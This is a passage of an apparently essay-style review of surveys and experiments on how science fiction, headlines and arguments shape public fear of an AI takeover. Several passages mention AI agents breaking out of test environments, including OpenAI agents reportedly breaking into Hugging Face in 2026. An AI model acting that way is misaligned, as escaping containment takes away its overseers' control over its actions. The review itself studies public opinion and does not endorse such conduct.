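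This study was large enough for its failure to find an effect to be informative. The data are reasonably compatible with each step up in viewing frequency multiplying the odds of using the Pandora's box frame by about 0.77 to 1.06. At the top of that range, going from hardly ever watching science fiction to watching it nearly every day, which is three steps, would multiply the odds by 1.19. If 13% of people who hardly ever watch it used the frame, about 15% of those who watch it nearly every day would.

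Viewing did predict whether people mentioned science fiction. The paper reports an odds ratio of 10.02, but the coefficient beside it is 0.28, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.32 (e^0.28). The 10.02 is presumably a misprint that makes the link look far stronger than it was.

So frequent viewers were more likely to use science fiction vocabulary when they thought about AI, but not more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control. Using that vocabulary also had little to do with people's attitudes toward AI. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who used the Pandora's box frame scored 0.26 points lower than otherwise similar people. People who mentioned science fiction scored only 0.03 points lower, well within the margin of error.

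People who followed technology news may have got the Pandora's box frame from the news. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 American news stories about AI from the months of the survey, and 33% used it. The social progress frame, which presents AI as a way of improving life, appeared in 55%, and people who followed technology news were more likely to use that one too. People interested in technology may have mentioned both frames more because they wrote longer answers, but that wouldn't explain why they were less likely than others to mention science fiction.

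### Science fiction fans and support for AI

The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), a press release on the March interviews, reports that 67% of people who frequently watched science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Fans were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society than to harm it. Paul Brewer found this fascinating because science fiction films often portray AI negatively.

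These raw percentages don't prove that films reassure people, just as Liang and Lee's correlation doesn't prove that films frighten them. Support for AI was higher among men, people with more education, people who relied on technology in daily life and, above all, people who deferred to scientific authority. These people may also like science fiction. Once Brewer and colleagues controlled for these and several other differences, each step up in viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support, which wasn't statistically significant.

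Controlling for so many differences between people can hide real effects of science fiction. If watching *Star Trek* as a child makes people trust scientists, and trusting scientists makes them support AI, then comparing only people with equal trust in scientists misses that effect. But the effect would make people more favourable to AI, so it would not be evidence that science fiction frightened the public.

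The autumn interviews allowed a stricter test. Brewer and colleagues compared people who had expressed the same level of support in March and checked whether the frequent viewers' support had moved in a different direction by the autumn. On average, it hadn't. Each step up in March viewing predicted 0.02 points more support, with a standard error of 0.03. Over all three steps, the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 0.24. Following technology news nearly every day, rather than hardly ever, predicted a rise of about 0.30.

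This test can detect only changes that happened within about six months. If *The Terminator* frightened someone at fourteen, her answer in March already reflected that fear, and she had no reason to change it by October. Cultivation is supposed to take years, so the lack of change over one summer is only weak evidence against it.

Gerbner and his colleagues also expected heavy viewing to make different groups more alike, since everyone would be absorbing the same stories. If so, the gap between men and women, or between Democrats and Republicans, should be narrower among heavy viewers of science fiction. Brewer and colleagues tested whether the effect of viewing differed between groups like these and found no significant differences.

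### News and conversation

An average effect near zero could hide opposite effects on different people. Brewer and colleagues therefore allowed the effect of viewing to depend on how much people followed technology news and talked about technology. On their estimates, one more step of viewing in March changes support for AI in the autumn by

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk.

Scores for news and talk appear to run from 0 (hardly ever) to 3 (nearly every day). A note in the paper gives 4 as the highest score, but there were only four possible answers, and the paper's predictions fit a scale that ends at 3. The average scores were 1.60 for news and 1.15 for talk.

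| | Hardly ever talks about technology | Talks an average amount | Talks nearly every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever follows technology news | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Follows an average amount | +0.12 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Follows it nearly every day | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.07 |

For a person with average habits, watching more science fiction makes practically no difference. The effect is substantial only for two groups in the table. Among people who follow technology news daily but hardly ever discuss technology, the keenest viewers should be 0.60 points (3 × 0.20) more supportive than those who hardly watch. Among people who discuss technology daily but follow no news about it, the keenest viewers should be 0.75 points less supportive. Both groups are probably small, because someone who talks about technology every day will usually follow some news about it.

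The paper's examples are extreme cases. It reports predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans who regularly follow technology news and 2.30 for similar people who don't watch science fiction. The formula gives a gap that large (0.59) only for people who hardly ever talk about technology. For people who talk about it an average amount, the gap is about 0.29.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news in 2020 taught fans to regard hostile machines as exaggerated and friendly ones as realistic. They had predicted this before looking at the data. They had not predicted the direction of the effect of conversation, and only afterwards proposed that menacing machines are a better topic of conversation than helpful ones. That guess is sensible but needs testing on a new sample. Letting the link between science fiction and support vary with news and conversation, and adding a third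 term for how those two habits combine, raised the share of differences in support that the model explains from 48.5% to 49.3%. Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating this result.

If they are right about the news, the 2020 pattern may no longer hold. Frequent reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments could make *The Terminator* seem more realistic to people who once discounted it because of what they learned from the news.

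Support for AI also doesn't reliably show whether someone fears a takeover. The scale combined three questions, about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. A person who fears a takeover might want more public research to prevent one, and a person who wants a ban might be worried only about her job. Brewer and colleagues recommend that later surveys ask about specific fears, including a threat to humanity's future. The closest result on takeover itself comes from Nader and colleagues' survey, also from spring 2020. In that survey, people who got information about AI from entertainment were not significantly more likely to think that AI could take over the world.

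### Studies of other samples and later years

Results for other technologies also vary. Young and Carpenter found that science fiction viewers had more reservations about robotics, but in other American surveys viewers were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. In a 2022 survey about AI-generated art, people who watched more science fiction were more likely both to support such art and to think that image generators steal artists' jobs and styles. Viewers may have stronger opinions on technology, both positive and negative, because the subject interests them, and a survey that measured only support would miss the negative ones.

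Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed nine studies from 2011 to 2023 and reached a much firmer conclusion, that negative portrayals significantly increase fear and anxiety about AI. But they searched for phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes" and "consequences of negative stereotypes", and included only studies of the influence of such stereotypes, so they could easily have missed a survey that asked about science fiction in general and found no effect. They also cite research suggesting that media portrayals have no simple linear effect on public opinion, which fits poorly with their summary. Because of how they chose the nine studies, their review is weaker evidence than one panel of 1,205 people.

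No large representative survey since the release of ChatGPT seems to have measured both science fiction viewing and fear of AI takeover. The closest in sample quality is SWPS University's *From The Matrix to Westworld*, for which Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 Poles in person in May 2023, alongside a separate study of how people interpret films and series. Kuba Piwowar, a sociologist at the university, concludes that people's thinking moves between human triumph and the victory of sinister machines, and that it surprisingly often follows paths laid down by writers and screenwriters. His conclusion is about the plots people have in mind, which they can know without being afraid.

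In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about two technologies that exist mainly in fiction, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. The researchers set quotas for age, sex, race, education, income and region, so the sample resembles the population but isn't random. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both technologies, although for planets the link was accounted for by how immersed they felt while watching. The link held for uploading even though *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds as prisoners and as victims of endless electrocution. Frightening stories may make a technology look exciting, or people who find such ideas exciting may seek out the stories. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the survey included no questions about a machine takeover.

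Some recent research measures exposure to hostile portrayals of AI directly, which is an improvement on asking about a whole genre. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* asked participants whether they had come across media that portray AI as undesirable or as a villain, how often, and how unpleasant they had found it. But the question grouped films, internet forums and news together as examples, so someone who had read news reports about dangerous chatbots could give the same answers as a fan of *The Terminator*. It also relies on memory, and people who are already uneasy about AI may remember villainous portrayals better.

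### What almost everyone has seen

All these surveys compare people within one culture, where almost everyone is familiar with the idea of dangerous machines. In February 2016, interviewers for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* telephoned 1,021 American adults and asked which film on a list was the best about artificial intelligence. *I, Robot* won with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18%. Only 19% hadn't seen any of them, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021).

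Comparing people who watch more science fiction with people who watch less can't detect an influence that has reached everybody. Imagine a country where people's average fear of AI would be 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 if nobody had ever made a film about hostile machines. The films, and the jokes and magazine covers that copy them, raise everyone's fear by 3 points, and watching the films every week adds another 0.1. A survey that compares weekly viewers with everybody else would detect the 0.1-point difference but not the 3-point increase they all share.

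Comparing people who have seen such films with the 19% who haven't would help only a little. In the CBS poll, those who haven't would number about 194, too few to detect a difference of less than about seven percentage points on most questions. They would also be unusual, and many would know the plots from other people, like the Budapest student who had never watched *The Terminator*.

The ceiling problem is a reason to distrust a finding of no effect, but it isn't evidence that films have had a large one. Anyone convinced that Hollywood frightened the public could use it to explain away any survey. The CBS poll suggests that most Americans had seen rebellious machines on screen without concluding that real ones would be impossible to switch off. Only 15% thought it pointless to give AI devices an off button because the machines would just turn themselves back on, while 68% thought an off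 button was a good idea. The poll was light-hearted, though, and also asked people where they would hide from a robot army. Even fewer people might have thought an off button pointless in a country without the films.

Exposure to any single film varies much more. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023) asked 2,201 American adults that April for their opinion of several films about AI. 60% didn't know or had no opinion of *M3GAN*, a horror film released a few months earlier about a lifelike doll, and 53% gave the same answer for Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). A new film therefore leaves many people who haven't seen it, but they differ from its audience in other ways. Among people aged 18 to 34, 38% had no opinion of *M3GAN*, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would largely mean comparing the young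 with the old. Interviewing the same people before and after such a film came out would avoid much of this problem, but it would measure only what one more film adds to the effect of all the earlier ones.

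## Experiments with films, images, headlines and arguments

Experiments avoid many of the problems of comparing viewers with non-viewers because researchers decide who sees what. Some researchers have used reminders, pictures and stories from science fiction, while others have used warnings and arguments.

### Reminders and pictures of film robots

In 2013, critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of scaring people with its language. Carpenter tested whether the phrase "killer robots" has that effect in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens, which she reported in Duck of Minerva. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots", and opposition hardly differed between the two groups. With 500 people in each group, only a gap of about six percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, so the phrase could still have a small effect. It could also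 frighten some people and, as one reader of her post feared, make the subject look silly to others.

Young and Carpenter later tested the phrase again on 1,000 Americans, half of whom answered the questions about films first, as a reminder of science fiction. Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference in the whole sample, according to their summary for Good Authority. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and the reminder increased their opposition. Young and Carpenter didn't give the size of either difference in the summary.

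Only part of this result is experimental. The keen viewers may have been more opposed for reasons unrelated to films. But the reminder was assigned at random, so its effect on keen viewers is better evidence that thinking about films can change an answer. There were few keen viewers, though. If they made up a fifth of the sample, about 100 who got the reminder were compared with about 100 who didn't, and chance alone can easily produce a gap of ten percentage points between groups that small. Researchers who find no effect in a whole sample and then examine subgroups will also sometimes find a difference by chance.

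Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested the effect of reminding people of films, not the effect of having watched them. They do have some other evidence. When they asked people for their reasons, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

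*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures instead of reminders. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that Brewer and colleagues also used. Everyone read a short definition of AI, then saw one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, each chosen at random.

- The text was either a sentence presenting AI as social progress, a sentence using the Pandora's box frame, both sentences, or nothing. The Pandora's box sentence mentioned that some people think AI "could spell the end of humanity".
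- The pictures showed either voice assistants from Amazon and Apple, two real personal robots, film villains, or nothing. The villains were a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous robot in one of the *Avengers* films.

On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the Pandora's box sentence, which mentioned humanity's end, averaged 2.41. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. People who read no sentence averaged 2.50, which is 0.09 points higher than the Pandora's box group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

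The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains beside the Pandora's box sentence. People who read the same sentence with other pictures or none scored about 2.48, judging from the published averages. The villains therefore seem to have lowered support by about a quarter of a point among people who read this warning. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, since it comes from the lowest of 16 groups.

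Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known enough about AI to draw a conclusion from the pictures alone, and that they learned from the sentence what the pictures meant. If so, Skynet works more like an illustration than an argument. It can strengthen a warning somebody else has given, much as the jokes may have prepared Marta for the news report.

### Whole stories

A film might have a much larger effect than a picture of a Terminator, which takes a second to look at. For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students a full-length film in about 2014. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory makes friends with his household robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. All the students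 then answered questions about robots that help care for elderly people.

The experiment didn't find that watching *Robot and Frank* made the students more willing to buy or use such robots, although the abstract connects the film with greater willingness. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had watched it were 0.16 points more willing, and the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.66. The film clearly increased how well the students felt they understood such robots. They scored a full point higher on that scale, and the difference was almost the same two weeks later.

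The claim about willingness comes from multiplying three links together. The film raised understanding by 1.00 point. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own values and life, and each point of that went with 0.79 points more willingness. Together they give

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30.

The study randomized only which film the students watched, so only the first link is experimental. Students who already liked the idea of care robots may have felt they understood the robots better and been more willing to use them, which would produce the other two links without any influence from the film. The measured effect on willingness was also only about half the calculated one. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology more clearly may put some people off it.

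*Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology and human pride might have had a worse effect on attitudes. Their clearest finding was that a film can give people a much clearer idea of a machine without noticeably changing what they want to do about it, and this may still apply to *The Terminator*.

Stories can change political opinions quite quickly, however. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction. The first, described in The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, randomly divided American adults into three groups. One group read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes teenagers fight to the death, and then watched scenes from the film. Another did the same with *Divergent*, a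 series set in a future United States that has split into factions. The third group saw neither. Both stories raised support for violent political action by about eight percentage points, according to Jones and Paris's summary for Good Authority. Violent scenes on their own did not have this effect.

Jones and Paris found that dystopian stories with rebellious heroes made people more willing to excuse rebellion. The stories didn't make people trust politics less or feel more powerless, though many critics of dystopian fiction would expect both. If films about hostile machines work in the same way, they might make people more willing to approve of drastic measures against AI without making them think a takeover is more likely. But Jones and Paris measured what people think is justified, so their study doesn't directly test fear of a takeover, which depends on what people think will happen.

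Science fiction may also be less persuasive than other fiction because its settings are unfamiliar. Appel and colleagues cite a 2014 study by David Rapp and others in which people read stories containing facts and later answered questions about the real world. People used facts from fantastic stories in their answers, but less than they used facts from ordinary stories.

### Headlines about catastrophe

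*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested news headlines about AI on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic risk, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

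The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a scale from 1 to 10, and ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is only 3% of the length of the scale, compared with 6% on the shorter one. The 0.31-point rise was also no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would probably succeed by luck.

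It isn't clear that these headlines made people more afraid of a takeover specifically. They also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not significant after correction. A general increase in unease about AI could therefore account for about half or more of the rise in the existential ratings. The ratings are also hard to interpret because Hoes and Gilardi asked about "capability", and they realised after the first experiment that people might be answering partly about how likely a harm is and partly about how bad it would be. They added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but they don't report in their written results how the catastrophic headlines affected the perceived likelihood of existential risks, which would be the closest measure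 of takeover fear.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction. In the third, people who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that governments and funders could still be distracted.

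### Arguments

Few researchers have given ordinary people a reason to expect catastrophe and measured the effect. In 2024, AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the probability again.

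In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If the people who changed their answers had done so at random, a split as uneven as 20 to 15 would happen about one time in fifteen, so the arguments may have had no effect. Some of the changes look random. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

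One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, but third for how compelling participants found it. A reader could reasonably find an argument about music convincing without being frightened by it, so this rating is little evidence about fear.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human failings, such as people having bad goals, building catastrophic tools or letting things happen too fast. Arguments about machines as a rival species or as agents with the wrong goals came next. One of these, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists as "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the standard argument for fearing an AI takeover.

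But the ranking is unreliable because only about 45 people read each argument. The participant who dropped from 26% to 0% lowered the average for the argument they read by almost 0.6 points, nearly half the average rise in the whole poll.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. That seems to conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since many catastrophic headlines are about what experts think. A commenter on the AI Impacts post offered a likely explanation, which is that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to human extinction, and many participants had started well above that. Someone who started at 24% would have a good reason to lower their estimate after reading it.

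Objections had a surprisingly large effect. In the first version of the poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. This suggests that many participants reacted to the overall impression a page gave rather than working through its premises, though the groups were small and AI Impacts didn't assign people to the two versions at random.

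A longer presentation may work better. The Harvard book talk in March 2026 spent about an hour on the full argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin also raised objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human goals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk.

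The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. The shift depended a great deal on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
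|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because people who know an argument have usually already made up their minds about it. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have persuaded some people that they had known less than they thought. The expert row is based on two people.

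The event had no comparison group, so its results don't show how the same people would have answered after an hour on another subject or a talk by LeCun. Some may have given higher estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. People who disliked the talk may also have left before the second survey or ignored it. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey had all kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

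The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried, whereas the people in the first AI Impacts poll became less worried. One difference is that Soares could reply. Another is that the audience there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and already put the danger at about even odds.

Campaigners have tested which messages make people act, which is a different question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. But this method only ranks messages against each other. A message about extinction could worry everybody and still come last because one about their children worried them more, or because they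 couldn't see what signing a petition would do about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, think films are part of the difficulty. Films help people imagine a loss of control, but may also make AI takeover seem as fictional as superhero villains. If that is true, *The Terminator* has made the philosophical argument harder to believe, nearly the opposite of what LeCun suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test the idea, and it fits poorly with Bingaman and colleagues' result, in which film villains seemed to strengthen a warning.

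The most recent message tests used real incidents. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then raising future catastrophes. A focus group can't measure how much any of these steps changed people's minds. But the advice suggests that campaigners can now use a news story to make the danger easy to picture, where they might once have needed a film.

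### Comparing stories with arguments

The table converts the average effects to a common scale, where 0 is the lowest possible answer and 100 is the highest. For Jones and Paris, the table uses the percentage-point figure they report.

| Study | What people saw | What the researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Pictures of film villains | Support for AI | Not significant |
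| Appel and colleagues | A film with a friendly robot | Willingness to use care robots | +4, not significant |
| Jones and Paris | Dystopian stories | Support for political violence | About +8 |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five catastrophic headlines | AI's capability to cause existential risks | +3 to +7 |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | About +1 |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | An hour of argument and discussion | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +6, with no comparison group |

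The experiments with fiction measured opinions about weapons, care robots, political violence and AI in general. None measured fear of an AI takeover, so they could have missed a rise in it. The table therefore doesn't show that warnings frighten people about AI while films don't.

The headlines and arguments were about catastrophe, and so were the questions the researchers then asked. People nearly always respond more to a question that closely matches what they have just read, so Hoes and Gilardi's participants might have reacted just as strongly to five scenes from *The Terminator*.

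Little is known about how long any of these effects last. Only Appel and colleagues questioned people again, about 16 days later, and the one clear effect they had found was still there. A story may even become more persuasive with time, as Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 for fiction in general. If the effects of arguments fade while those of stories last, a test on the same day would overstate the importance of arguments. The reverse is also possible, since people who accept an argument may keep finding news that seems to confirm it.

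### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to receive either a story about a machine takeover or an argument for expecting one, and then asked how likely they think a takeover is. The closest is a 2015 study by Martina Mara and Appel, which Appel and colleagues describe. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it, but neither text was meant to show that robots are dangerous.

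An experiment in *The As-If Machine* (2026) could serve as a model, though it was about public funding for science. The researchers randomly assigned 1,007 Americans to three groups of similar size. One group used an AI tool to write a personal story about delayed medical care. Another read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and a third used the same tool to write about a harmless subject, such as meeting a celebrity. Comparing the first and third groups separates the effect of the subject from the effect of spending six minutes writing with the tool.

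An experiment comparing the effects of fiction and argument could use four groups. Everyone would read one story and one article of the same length, and only the topics would differ between groups.

| | Article about something else | Article arguing that a takeover is likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Story about something else** | Comparison group | Argument only |
| **Story about a takeover** | Fiction only | Fiction and argument |

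The last group is needed because fiction and argument may change each other's effects. If Bingaman and colleagues' result applies here, people who read both should be more afraid than the two separate effects added together would make them. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, they should be less afraid than that, because the story makes the argument look silly.

To compare fiction with argument, the researchers would have to separate the stories from the reasoning. HAL would be a poor choice because he gives a reason for resisting disconnection, and the article would have to leave out the paperclip machine because that example is itself a story. The researchers would also need several stories and several arguments. With only one of each, they couldn't tell whether a difference in effect came from the use of fiction or argument, or from one text being more engaging than the other.

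The main question should name the outcome, for example AI systems taking control from people against their will within 30 years. Separate questions about jobs and misuse would show whether people had become more afraid of a takeover or just more uneasy about AI in general. The researchers should also ask people to explain their answers in their own words, because someone persuaded by the argument may still talk about Skynet. They should repeat all the questions after two weeks and after six months.

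Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

16 / *d*²

people in each group. The groups in *The As-If Machine* were big enough to detect a difference of about 0.22. An effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found for their two sentences, 0.17, would need about 550 people per group. But the difference between the effect of a story and the effect of an argument is likely to be smaller than either effect alone. If it were 0.1, each group would need 1,600 people and the whole experiment 6,400. That is expensive but possible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their three experiments.

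Even a perfect version of the experiment would probably favour the argument, because most adults have already encountered stories about hostile machines but not a careful argument about AI risk. The Harvard audience's reaction suggests that people respond most to what is new to them.

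## How concern has changed over time and differs between countries

Experiments measure how one text affects a few thousand people on one day, while polls that repeat a question for years can show changes in a whole country. Polls can also help narrow down the causes, because whatever raised people's fear must have happened before the fear rose. Americans became much more concerned about AI in general between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and they have stayed that way. Their concern that AI will end the human race fell after 2023 but rose again, and in April 2026 it was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier.

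### What the repeated polls show

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. It names two YouGov series among the few exceptions, but neither is about an AI takeover. In one, YouGov asks workers whether they worry about automation of their jobs, and in the other it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

The closest series is another by YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 19% of 20,810 American adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov asked again that November, and later results are available from late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), 2025 (two results in YouGov, 2025) and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The question doesn't specify how extinction would happen, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI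 to design a virus could also say they were concerned.

The table sets these results beside two measures of general concern, including the Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life.

| Fieldwork | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | – | – |
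| December 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| April 2023 | – | – | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | – | – |
| November 2023 | – | – | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | – | – |
| Late 2024 | – | 34% | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 40% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| April 2026 | – | 46% | 45% |
| June 2026 | 52% | – | – |

YouGov's recent polls have about 1,100 respondents each, so a difference between two of them must be 5 or 6 points to be statistically significant. The fall in concern about extinction from 46% to 36% and the later rise to 45% are both clearly larger than that. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is only just large enough.

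That increase may have had little to do with extinction itself. Over the same three months, the share of people who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. The share rose from 45% to 50% for dependence on technology and from 41% to 46% for the loss of face-to-face contact. People seem to have become more worried about AI in general, and their concern about extinction rose along with their other concerns.

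Americans also worry less about extinction than about most other possible results of AI. In a YouGov survey in the spring of 2026, 18% were very concerned about extinction, while at least 37% were very concerned about each of the fifteen other results in the survey. The figure was 63% for deepfakes, 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45% for job replacement.

Even with identical wording, the polls aren't fully comparable. In April 2023 the extinction question was the last of three. In April 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire about AI, after questions on weapons and conscious machines, which may have made people more uneasy. The 2025 and 2026 surveys also covered only citizens. Small changes of wording can have odd effects too. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than for AI. That figure should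 be at least as high as the one for AI, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also remind people of a particular story.

Measures of general concern also conflict. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, while YouGov found that they worsened sharply in the first half of 2025. Overall concern can also stay steady while people's specific worries change. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, but Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026.

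### Setting the polls against events

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him.

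When Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, general concern about AI was no higher than it had been a year earlier. By the following August, it had risen by 14 points. A change in how people took the survey can't explain the rise, because Pew ran its panel entirely online until June 2024. Concern rose among both younger and older Americans.

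But during those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much better model, and newspapers reported warnings about jobs, cheating and misinformation as well as extinction. We can't tell from Pew's figures which of these mattered. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the jump may not include any increase in fear of an AI takeover.

YouGov's extinction series can't fill this gap, because it began four months after ChatGPT appeared. It does give some evidence about the effect of the extinction statement, since concern was at 46% two months before the statement and 43% six months after it. The statement may have frightened people for a few weeks, but YouGov detected no lasting increase in concern.

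The events of 2026 are even harder to assess, because YouGov's April survey came before the break-in and Amodei's appeal, and the most alarming results since then come from polls with different questions. Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

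In early June, by contrast, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could truthfully say that it is unlikely, that it is a moderate risk and that it concerns them, so the difference between the polls doesn't necessarily mean that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

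| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, different question | Reported August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
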